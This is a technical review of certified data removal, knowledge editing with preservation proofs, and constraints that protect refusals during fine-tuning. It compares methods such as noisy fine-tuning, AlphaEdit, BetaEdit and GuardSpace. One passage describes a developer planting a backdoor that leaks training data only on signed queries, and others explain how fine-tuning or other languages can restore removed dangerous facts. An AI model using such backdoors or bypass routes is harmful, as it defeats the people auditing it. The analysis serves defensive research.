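With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8Δ. Every parameter receives noise, so the total noise has a length of about σ√d. In a network with 20,000 parameters, that is almost 700 times the size of the error it masks, and with 8 billion parameters the ratio would be more than 400,000. A loose bound on Δ therefore ruins accuracy, and a bound that is too small makes the certificate false.

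A developer may be unable to verify the constants behind Δ. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) points out that the damped method requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the optimal model and assumes that only one model is optimal. The method also requires a smooth loss, but many networks use activation functions with kinks, where the gradient jumps and no finite smoothness constant exists.

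For smooth networks, a developer can estimate the constants in the proof. Guo and Cao suggest estimating the largest curvature with a few rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. The result is usually too low and applies to only one point, whereas the proof needs an upper bound that holds throughout a region. The developer might therefore report ε = 1 when the true value is much larger.

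Guo and Cao are concerned that deletion requests tend to cluster on particular groups or topics. Removing such data changes the mix of training examples, which moves the retrained model further from the original and loosens the bound. When they tested the damped method on a small image classifier, it fell further behind retraining as this shift grew. Requests made for safety reasons would often cluster this way, since a developer who removes dangerous material is likely to remove everything on one subject. Guo and Cao's alternative takes several shorter Newton steps, each within a region where the quadratic approximation should be reliable, but it still needs a smoothness constant for each region.

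### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) presents a way to remove data without assuming convexity. It uses the fact that training runs with and without the deleted data can start from the same weights and then drift apart. The developer saves a checkpoint during training, returns to it when a deletion request arrives, repeats the last K of the T training steps on the remaining data, and adds noise to the weights before releasing them.

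The proof assumes that the loss is smooth with constant L, which limits how fast its gradient changes. One gradient step with learning rate η can then multiply the distance between two runs by at most 1 + ηL. If the gradients have length at most G and the developer deletes m of n examples, the expected distance from the retrained model is at most

2Gm((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K)/(nL).

For a convex loss and a small enough learning rate, steps on the same data never increase the distance between two runs, so the bound is only 2ηGm(T − K)/n. If G = 1, L = 10 and η = 0.01, and the developer deletes 1% of the data and repeats the last 900 of 1,000 steps, the convex bound is 0.02, while the general bound is about 5 × 10³⁸. No choice of K short of full retraining would make the general bound useful.

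The general bound is much tighter for short training with small steps. If η is 0.0001 in the same example, the bound falls to about 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 for a convex loss. Light fine-tuning could therefore qualify in principle, if someone could establish L.

The amount of noise required is another obstacle. Mu and Klabjan's proof for random mini-batches bounds only the average distance, so the noise must also cover occasional runs that end much further away. With ε = 1 and a δ parameter of 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of the noise added to each parameter is about 480,000 times the bound on the average distance.

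Their main comparison with descent-to-delete shows how the updates behave, but it leaves out the noise, so it doesn't show how much a certificate would reduce accuracy. On hospital records, rewinding moved a small network towards the retrained one, while continuing training from the final weights moved it away from both the original and the retrained model. On face images, continuing training from the final weights of a ResNet-18 barely changed it at first. Rewinding lowered its accuracy on the deleted images, but its distance from the retrained model hardly changed. Many papers use continued training on the remaining data as their basic removal method, though it has no proof for non-convex losses.

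Other methods add noise during the original training as well. After enough noisy steps, the distribution of possible models can settle into a limit that no longer depends on where training began, so further training on the remaining data removes the influence of the deleted data. Koloskova and colleagues note that these proofs also need a smoothness constant to set the noise, and further conditions such as a bounded loss. The proofs also don't apply to a model that has already been trained without added noise.

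### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues certify removal without assuming that the loss is convex or even smooth. Their method fine-tunes the model on the remaining data and limits the size of everything that could carry information about the deleted data. The proof compares two runs, one that starts from the model trained on all the data and one that starts from a model trained without the deleted part:

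1. The method first shrinks the weights, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀. The two starting points are then at most 2C₀ apart, whatever training produced them.
2. At each step, it clips the gradient to a length of at most C₁. With learning rate η, a step can push the two runs apart by at most 2ηC₁.
3. After each step, it adds Gaussian noise, which hides part of the difference between the runs.

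Over T steps, the noise has to hide a total difference of 2(C₀ + ηC₁T). The cost of hiding a difference in one step grows with its square, so spreading the work over T steps divides the total cost by T. The noise that suffices at each step is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(ε²T).

Convexity normally guarantees that gradient steps do not push two runs apart. Clipping gives a weaker guarantee, a limit on how far apart the steps can push them, but it holds for any loss. The proof holds however much the features change during training, because it doesn't use a linear approximation, a minimum or a Hessian. The developer chooses every quantity in the formula, so none has to be estimated. A certificate based on curvature, however, holds only if its constants are correct for the particular network.

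Mu and Klabjan point out that this guarantee is weaker than Guo and colleagues' version. It compares the model after data removal with a retrained model that has been through the same noisy fine-tuning, rather than with the retrained model itself. A procedure that set every weight to zero would satisfy this definition with ε = 0. The noise could also damage a model's refusals without affecting the certificate, because it would damage them in the comparison model too.

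### What the noise costs

Koloskova and colleagues report one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and η = 0.01. For those values, together with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives the least noise at 200 steps. Even then, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 29, while the network's entire weight vector has a length of at most 20.

The method can also shrink the weights at every step to reduce the noise. The simple formula for this version applies if each step shrinks them by at least half. The CIFAR-10 run halved the weights 30 times, which left less than a billionth of their original size. The noise was much larger than what remained, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

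The developer can then fine-tune normally on the remaining data without weakening the guarantee. In the table, noisy fine-tuning uses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each experiment removes data from an image classifier.

| Trainable network | Data | Target accuracy | Epochs after noisy fine-tuning | Epochs when retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 20,000 parameters | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 10 | 18 |
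| Small convolutional network, 20,000 parameters | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 23 | 30 |
| Three-layer head on a frozen ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 32 | 34 |

An epoch is one pass through the data. The savings shrink as the target rises, to only about 6% in the last row. Differentially private training, which adds enough noise from the start to hide any group of deleted examples, did far worse. On CIFAR-100 it never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with ε = 50.

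*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a reason to doubt Koloskova and colleagues' conclusion that the noisy model keeps useful information from the original. The proof covers any two starting points, so one can be the trained model and the other a network with random weights. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning followed by ordinary training misses its accuracy target in 5% of runs from the trained model. With ε = 1, it can miss the target in at most about 14% of runs from random weights. If this procedure is faster than retraining, then retraining could use the same procedure from random weights and be just as fast. Dolgova and Stich present this as a tension in such guarantees, not a strict impossibility, because reaching the target slightly less often might take much less training time.

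### Adding the noise in blocks

Noise harms larger networks more, because the same amount per weight adds up to a longer noise vector. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover over 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into k blocks and run the noisy updates on one block at a time while the others stay fixed. Each weight still receives the noise the proof requires, but a single step disturbs only 1/k of the weights, so the noise vector is shorter by a factor of √k. With four blocks, it is half as long. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, but they prove that the whole schedule can still meet the same ε and δ.

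They tested the method on a network with 4.36 million parameters for handwritten digits, and on ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny for CIFAR-10. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and several values of ε, accuracy fell less during removal and recovered better afterwards than when adding noise to all the weights at once. In a separate test, they removed an entire class of CIFAR-10 images. This gave 83.4% test accuracy in less than a minute, while retraining gave 86.1% in 46 minutes.

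Part of this success comes from a different assumption. The original proof allows the two starting models to be up to 2C₀ apart. Dolgova and Stich replace this limit with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, based on ten pairs of training runs. The runs in each pair share their random choices and differ only in whether they include the deleted data. This also avoids the problem with random starting weights, because the guarantee no longer covers arbitrary starting points.

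Ten pairs are too few to establish the limit with the confidence that δ implies. If the distance stays below some value in all ten, we can be 95% confident only that a new pair would exceed it less than about 26% of the time. Reducing that to 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 pairs. The theorem still applies if the estimate is correct, but the certificate then depends on a measured property of the network, as the damped Newton step does. A developer who later finds the estimate too low can still recalculate ε for the same run without repeating the removal.

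### Who can check a certificate?

A certificate describes the procedure that produced a model, so nobody can confirm it from the model's answers alone. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove this for differential privacy in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*. A dishonest developer could build a model that reveals its training data only when a query contains a secret digital signature. Without the signing key, no practical test could distinguish this model from one trained honestly. The same method would defeat a query-based test of data removal.

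An outside checker therefore has to verify the training procedure, which is much easier for convex losses. With a convex loss, the checker can use the model's gradient on the data to confirm that it is close to the minimum, without checking the whole training run. Bell and colleagues build a cryptographic check on this principle and say that it extends to approximate data removal. Their check took about 3 hours on a laptop for logistic regression on handwritten digits, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked nearly all of the training. For noisy fine-tuning of a deep network, the checker would have to verify the clipping and the noise at every step.

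### How large a model can have a certificate?

The largest network certified for all its weights in these experiments is ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, and its certificate depends on the estimated distance. The largest network certified without such an estimate has 20,000 parameters. Models that use frozen public features can be much larger, because only the part trained on private data needs a certificate.

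None of these experiments certifies removal from the weights of a language model. Guo and colleagues come closest, with a linear film-review classifier on top of frozen RoBERTa features. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data protection methods, counts 98 papers on approximate removal without a certificate, 14 with a certificate for convex losses and 11 with one for non-convex losses. The survey's own test on a 7-billion-parameter language model used three uncertified methods, and the model's accuracy went up on two of the three tasks it was supposed to forget.

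LoRA might make it practical to certify the removal of fine-tuning data. A rank-16 adapter on 128 square weight matrices of width 4,096 has about 17 million trainable parameters, not many more than ResNet-18. If the pretrained weights stayed frozen and had never depended on the deleted data, only the adapter would need noise. We don't yet know whether the model would still write well with that noise added.

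A developer who has kept the pretrained weights can more simply repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted data. This gives ε = 0 for any loss and needs no added noise. Repeating the fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so noisy removal is worth considering only if it takes even less. Neither method removes what the model learned from similar text in pretraining.

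## Does a model edit with a preservation proof leave everything else unchanged?

No, AlphaEdit's proof covers only one layer's output on a sample of inputs, and in practice the method meets the proof's main assumption only approximately. A few hundred edits usually have small side effects, but several thousand can ruin a model.

### One layer as a linear memory

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W. ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods by Meng and colleagues, treat W as a memory that maps a key k to a value Wk. The key encodes a subject and a relation, such as "The latest Olympic Game was held in", and the value encodes the answer, such as "Paris". The network as a whole is nonlinear, but Wk is linear in W, so an editing method can calculate the weight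 change by least squares.

Suppose an edit should make the key k₁ produce a new value v₁. The current error is r = v₁ − Wk₁, and the weight change Δ must satisfy Δk₁ = r. Many changes do, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys from a large body of text. The mean squared change in the outputs on those keys is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. Minimizing it under the constraint gives ΔC = uk₁ᵀ for some vector u, and the constraint then determines u:

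Δ = r k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The remaining mean squared disturbance is ‖r‖²/(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁). If C is invertible, this is never zero, so even the best exact edit changes something else.

MEMIT edits many facts at once. If the columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, R contains their errors and K₀ contains the keys to preserve, MEMIT minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

This is a convex problem whatever the network's training loss looks like. Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, so

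Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

These formulas describe how to write a fact into a layer. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the model doesn't necessarily store the old fact in the same place.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones, because both terms are in the same sum. AlphaEdit tries to avoid the trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on K₀:

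1. Collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, as the columns of a matrix U, and let P = UUᵀ. Then PK₀ = 0.
3. Replace Δ by ΔP. The preservation term is now zero, so drop it. Add a penalty on the size of the change and another on changes to the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ.

The method then minimizes ‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖². Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms in ΔP gives

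ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I)⁻¹.

For a single edit with no earlier ones, this simplifies to ΔP = r k₁ᵀP/(1 + s), where s = k₁ᵀPk₁ measures how much of the new key lies in the null space. The edit produces a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change. If the new key lies entirely in the preserved directions, s is zero and the edit does nothing.

The table compares the methods on a memory that maps each key, a pair of numbers, to one number. The keys to preserve are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.1), and the edit should raise the output on (1, 1) by 1. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are 1 and 0.01, and AlphaEdit treats the smaller one as zero.

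| Method | Weight change | Change on (1, 1) | Change on a | Change on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest exact change | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ROME | (0.0099, 0.990) | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| MEMIT | (0.0098, 0.980) | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 0.098 |
| AlphaEdit | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

AlphaEdit leaves the output on a unchanged, but it still changes the output on b. A weaker penalty on the size of the edit would bring the result closer to its target of 1, but it would also nearly double the change in the output on b.

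### What the proof covers

If PK₀ is exactly zero, the preservation equation (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ holds. Because the layer is linear, its output also stays the same on any weighted sum of the keys in K₀.

Under these conditions, the result can extend to the whole model. If every token of a prompt produces a key of this kind, the edited layer gives the same output at every position, so the later layers receive the same inputs and the model gives the same answer. The argument also works for edits to several layers, applied to each layer in turn from the lowest. Fang and colleagues describe their result as this stronger, whole-model guarantee.

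### The null space is approximate

In practice, K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, as Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit*. It then has no zero eigenvalues, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could not edit anything. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a cut-off as zero. The cut-off is usually 0.02, although Fang and colleagues' paper gives 0.01.

If we average K₀K₀ᵀ over the sampled keys, each eigenvalue is the mean squared size of the keys along one direction. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 falls below the cut-off, so edits may change the weights along it by any amount. A weight change of size 10 along this direction changes the outputs on keys that the method is supposed to preserve by a mean square of 10² × 0.01 = 1.

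A weaker guarantee still holds. With a cut-off of τ, the mean squared disturbance on the sampled keys is at most τ‖ΔP‖², which is 2 when ‖ΔP‖ is 10 and τ is 0.02. After any number of edits, a developer can calculate this bound or the disturbance itself.

The disturbance grows with the square of the total change, so successive edits that point the same way cause more of it than perpendicular edits do. Suppose each of 100 edits has size 0.1 and uses directions with a value of 0.01. The total disturbance is 0.01 if the edits are perpendicular to each other, but 1 if they all point the same way, because the total change then has size 10.

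*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the projection has surprisingly little effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the layer's roughly 14,000 directions exceed the cut-off, so P is almost the identity matrix. Over most of the range of penalties tested, removing the projection barely changed the success of the edits or their effect on related facts. The penalty on the size of the change made a much larger difference. Lowering the cut-off protected related facts better but made the edits fail more often. AlphaEdit's good results are therefore weak evidence that its preservation proof works in practice.

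### Knowledge outside the sample

The projection can protect only the directions that appear in the keys sampled from Wikipedia, which contains little of the mathematics and code that language models can write. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that mathematical and coding abilities collapsed far sooner than general language ability under every preservation method they used.

To test whether the sample was responsible, the researchers made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-Instruct with MEMIT, taking the keys to preserve either from Wikipedia or from a mixture that matched the model's pretraining data. Switching from Wikipedia to the mixture raised the edited model's accuracy from 14.0% to 23.8% on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 35.2% to 48.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were almost equal, at 77.6% and 77.4%, so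 a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

Even facts that resemble the sample can change. In CounterFact, the most common test set for editing, each edit replaces a true fact with a false one, and specificity is the model's score on related subjects that the edits should not affect. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 such edits to LLaMA3-8B, specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. On another test set, ZsRE, AlphaEdit's specificity didn't fall.

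### Keys that move

The proof also assumes that each prompt keeps producing the same key. People usually edit several layers, such as layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA3. If an edit to layer 4 slightly changes that layer's output on some prompt, the prompt's keys in layers 5 to 8 also change, possibly in directions that the projections there don't protect.

Fine-tuning moves the keys much more than editing does. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations substantially more and often weakens earlier edits. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models retained edited facts less reliably than facts from pretraining. If a developer used an edit to remove a dangerous fact, a customer's fine-tuning could therefore undo it. The preservation equation doesn't protect against this, because it only compares the model just before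 and just after the edit.

Combining edits can also break the guarantee. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties and merged the results with a standard rule that weights each update by a matrix. Each party's update satisfied the null-space constraint almost perfectly, but about 14% of the merged update, measured by its norm, lay outside the null space. Making all the edits centrally gave 64.4% specificity and 97.1% edit success, while merging gave 60.2% and 79.7%. A plain average would have kept the constraint, because an average of matrices that map K₀ to zero also maps K₀ to zero. They also derive a merging rule that keeps the constraint and brings the results close to those of central editing.

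### Thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues define knowledge leakage as the size of (W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀, which should be zero according to AlphaEdit's proof. They measured it over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout and was often larger than MEMIT's. A likely reason is that MEMIT penalizes changes to the preserved keys, whereas AlphaEdit omits this penalty on the assumption that the projection makes it unnecessary.

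The paper's own method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty and recomputes the projection about every 1,000 edits, to protect earlier edits as well as the original sample. The table shows how often the new answer was the model's top prediction after CounterFact edits made one at a time. All three methods penalize changes to earlier edits.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
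| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

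A score of zero means the model is broken, not just that it has lost the edits. When the LLaMA3 and Qwen3 models scored zero, they also scored only 10 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with about 60 for working models.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments and got similar results. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, edit success was 99.3% and specificity was 69.0%. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where edit success was 99.8% and specificity fell by only 4 points. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. On Gemma-2, edit success was 45% and specificity fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra normalization step after Gemma-2's feed-forward block. That step could cause errors in calculating the new value, but it wouldn't invalidate the preservation equation, since normalizing an unchanged output gives an unchanged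 result.

Some of their results for longer runs may be unreliable. They count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a broken model that guesses at random scores about 50%. All four models they tested scored 48% to 49% after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J then scored 98% after 10,000. That figure covers all 10,000 edits, so at least 95% of the first 5,000 would have had to start working again, although later edits aren't designed to restore earlier ones. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-J still worked well after 5,000 edits. An error in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely than a real collapse and recovery. The result for LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits is more convincing because its 69% success rate is close to the 67% that Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *EvoEdit* for the same model and batch size.

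Suresh and Hariharan also tested refusals with XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. LLaMA3-8B's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply, even though the edits only changed facts. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Edited models often wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, while the scores based on probabilities still looked normal. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or the published code caused this.

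### What reduces the damage

Penalizing changes to earlier edits helps a great deal. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, LLaMA3-8B retained 95.6% of 2,000 edits and scored 59.8 on MMLU with this penalty, but retained none and scored 10.0 without it. They prove that the penalty reduces the total weight change, provided no two updates point in opposing directions. A smaller total change tightens the bound τ‖ΔP‖² on the disturbance.

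That condition is reasonable when every edit concerns a different subject and the method computes the key at the subject's last token. When Liu and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys overlapped heavily. Even with the penalty, only 54.7% of edits worked after 300 edits, and the model had broken down by 2,000 edits.

Refreshing the projection protects earlier edits further. Lyu and colleagues update it after every edit. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, then retested the first 100. Accuracy on these fell by 53% with AlphaEdit but by only 2% with their method. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, their method had a success rate of 98.3% and a specificity of 63.9%, compared with 66.8% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. *ManiEdit* (2026) measured the interference between edits directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that a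 refreshed projection substantially reduced it over 500 edits.

Lyu and colleagues also bound the error from discarding small singular values. The bound grows with the number of edits until it reaches 1. Two projections can't differ by more than 1, so at that point the bound guarantees nothing about preservation.

These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit's projection has little effect. Yang and colleagues tested the original projection, which protects only the initial sample, over 1,000 edits. The large gains come from protecting earlier edits over much longer runs. Liu and colleagues found that this protection also kept MEMIT working for 10,000 edits.

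For mathematics and code, better samples of keys help most. Kwon and colleagues prompt the model with a single random token, let it generate text freely, and collect the keys from that text. This takes about two hours per model and needs no training data. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit in batch mode, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of GSM8K problems when the editing used these keys, compared with 10.9% when it used keys from Wikipedia.

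### One edit or thousands?

After one edit, a developer can reasonably claim that the layer's output on the sampled keys has barely changed, and can calculate by how much. The claim that general abilities are intact rests on experiments, though their results are encouraging for small numbers of edits. Liu and colleagues' stricter measure of specificity requires the correct answer to be the model's top prediction. On that measure, LLaMA3-8B scored 22.3% before editing and 19.4% after 300 edits with AlphaEdit.

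Even a single edit with a preservation proof doesn't leave everything else unchanged. Language models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "was built by". An edit to the tower's location at that token therefore changes the layer's output by the same amount in both prompts. Later layers may prevent the change from affecting the answer about the builder, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

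An edit can also fail to carry over to other languages, because the same fact can have very different keys in each. Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change facts in Llama-3.1-8B with English prompts. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi and 54% in Urdu. A developer who removes a dangerous fact in English could easily leave it available in another language.

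After thousands of edits, the developer can still calculate the disturbance on the sampled keys, but other claims need new tests because the edits can damage some abilities and not others. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit, LLaMA3-8B still scored 57.4 on MMLU, but its specificity had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

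## Can fine-tuning be kept away from safety behaviour by a constraint set at the start?

A constraint set at the start can reduce the damage fine-tuning does to safety behaviour, but it can't reliably prevent it. Training can later turn towards the directions that affect refusals, and those directions can change as the model learns.

### The case for orthogonality

Suppose refusals depend on only a few directions in parameter space, and the gradient of the new task is orthogonal to all of them. A training step then moves the model only in directions that don't affect refusals, so fine-tuning should not change refusals.

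Springer and colleagues make this argument precise before they attack it. They measure a safety skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. The damage from fine-tuning is the fall in this average. They assume that the original model already gives every ideal response exactly the right probability. The damage then equals the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the relevant prompts, and for a small parameter change Δ it is about

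½ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly parameter changes affect the model's output probabilities. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions.

Their flat-geometry theorem considers a step of length η in a random direction. With n parameters, the expected damage is

η² tr(F)/(2n)

plus terms of order η³, where tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues. If d sensitive directions have equal eigenvalues and the other eigenvalues are zero, this is d/n of the damage from an equally long step along one of them, the same tiny fraction as in the rough argument about random changes.

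Fine-tuning isn't random, so some defences enforce a constraint instead of relying on chance. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GuardSpace, which works like null-space editing. It records the inputs X that each layer receives for a set of harmful prompts and builds a matrix P with PX = 0. The layer then uses W′ + BAP as its weight matrix, and training changes only A and B. Because BAPX is zero whatever A and B are, the layer's output on the recorded inputs can't change. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also computes a projection once, on the aligned model, and adds a constraint on activations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses a fixed subspace for guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or benign.

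SafeLoRA, a 2024 method by Hsu and others, instead derives its subspace from the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a finished LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto this subspace, SafeLoRA replaces it with the projection, so that it stays within the alignment directions. GuardSpace, by contrast, keeps updates out of the directions that harmful prompts use.

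### How curvature can bend the path

Springer and colleagues argue that orthogonality at the start doesn't last. In their Alignment Instability Condition, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H is its Hessian, and P is the projection onto the d most sensitive directions, all at the original parameters. The condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
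2. **Initial orthogonality:** the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds.

After training for a time t, which is the learning rate times the number of steps when the steps are small, the parameters have moved by

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

plus terms of order t³. The term −tg has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but Hg does. If we weight the movement along each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, the drift is at least about γt²/2. The damage is half the square of the drift, or γ²t⁴/8.

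The same growth occurs in a model with two parameters. Let a measure progress on the new task and let s measure movement along a single safety direction, with both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a + cas, and the damage to refusals is ks²/2. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is ca, which is zero at the start. But a grows to about t, so s changes at a rate of about −ct and reaches about −ct²/2. The damage is then about kc²t⁴/8. With c = 0.1 and k = 100, it is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16.

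Initial orthogonality is still useful because it limits damage early in training. Without it, drift grows in proportion to t, and damage grows in proportion to t² rather than t⁴, which is much smaller when t is small.

### What linearity would secure

A linearized model's output gradients never change, so every step of plain gradient descent moves its parameters by a weighted sum of the same vectors, its output gradients on the training examples. If all these vectors are orthogonal to the sensitive directions, every update is too, however long training lasts. Similarly, if the NTK K(x, x′) is zero for a harmful prompt x and every training example x′, training never changes the linearized model's output on x.

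It isn't enough for these vectors to be orthogonal to the safety direction on average. Suppose the outputs on two training examples are 2a + s and a − s, where s is the parameter along the safety direction. Both targets are 1, and training starts at a = s = 0. With squared error, the initial loss gradient is −(2, 1) − (1, −1) = (−3, 0), which has no component along s. But the error on the first example shrinks faster, so the two examples' effects on s stop cancelling, and training ends at a = 2/3 and s = −1/3. The model moves along the safety direction even though it is exactly linear and its loss is convex. The Alignment Instability Condition requires orthogonality only on average.

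The loss −a + cas behaves differently. If the loss is minus the output on a single example, that output is a − cas, and its linearization is a. Linearized training would leave s at zero, so all of the drift comes from the change in the output gradient, which means the features move.

In general, both effects contribute to Hg, the first through the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian and the second through the network's curvature. If each example's gradient is orthogonal to the sensitive directions, the Gauss-Newton part adds nothing to the coupling, and only the network's curvature can cause drift. A developer who checked this for every example, and could show that training stayed in the lazy regime, would have a real argument that the drift is small.

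This reasoning also holds only for plain gradient descent. The gradient (2, 1) is orthogonal to a safety direction (1, −2), but an early step of Adam follows only the gradient's signs, along (1, 1), which is not orthogonal to that direction. Projecting the gradients before Adam rescales them therefore doesn't keep the updates orthogonal. GuardSpace avoids this problem because P is part of the model, so it applies whatever the optimizer does.

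### Fixed projections and moving directions

Springer and colleagues' drift theorem describes training without a projection. In the two-parameter example, if we remove the s component of every update, both s and the damage stay at zero. Their case against fixed projections therefore depends on the separate claim that the sensitive directions change during training.

Suppose the damage is instead k(s − ba²/2)²/2, so that refusals are intact along the curve s = ba²/2 rather than a straight line. At the start, the damage is sensitive only to s, so a projection computed there holds s at zero. But as a grows to t, the model moves away from the curve, and the damage reaches kb²t⁴/8. The damage again grows as the fourth power of t, even though the model never moves in the protected direction.

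Recomputing the projection helps in this example. If we compute it ten times at equal intervals of a, instead of once, the model follows ten short tangents to the curve. It ends a tenth as far from the curve, with a hundredth of the damage. Each new projection prevents further damage but doesn't undo what has already happened.

The same example shows that the fourth-power law can fail. In ordinary training, s drifts to −ct²/2 while the curve moves to bt²/2, so the damage is about k(b + c)²t⁴/8. If b = −c, the model drifts along the curve and the damage grows only as t⁸, even though all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition hold. The written proof of the law does not account for this case because it drops an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix on rotating directions also requires the coupling to be stronger than the rotation, a condition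 this example doesn't meet.

GuardSpace's guarantee doesn't depend on F or on the gradient. If PX is exactly zero in every trainable layer, training can't change the model's output on the recorded prompts, no matter how long it lasts or how curved the loss is. But the guarantee has the same limits as null-space editing and covers only the recorded tokens. If X contains harmful prompts but not the model's replies, it protects only the first word of a refusal.

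### Does the damage have to be large?

Where the fourth-power law holds, it is a lower bound with an unknown constant. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 steps correspond to t = 0.05. The formula then gives damage of 1 nat only if γ is about 1,100. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ, because the second-order calculation takes too much computation for large models.

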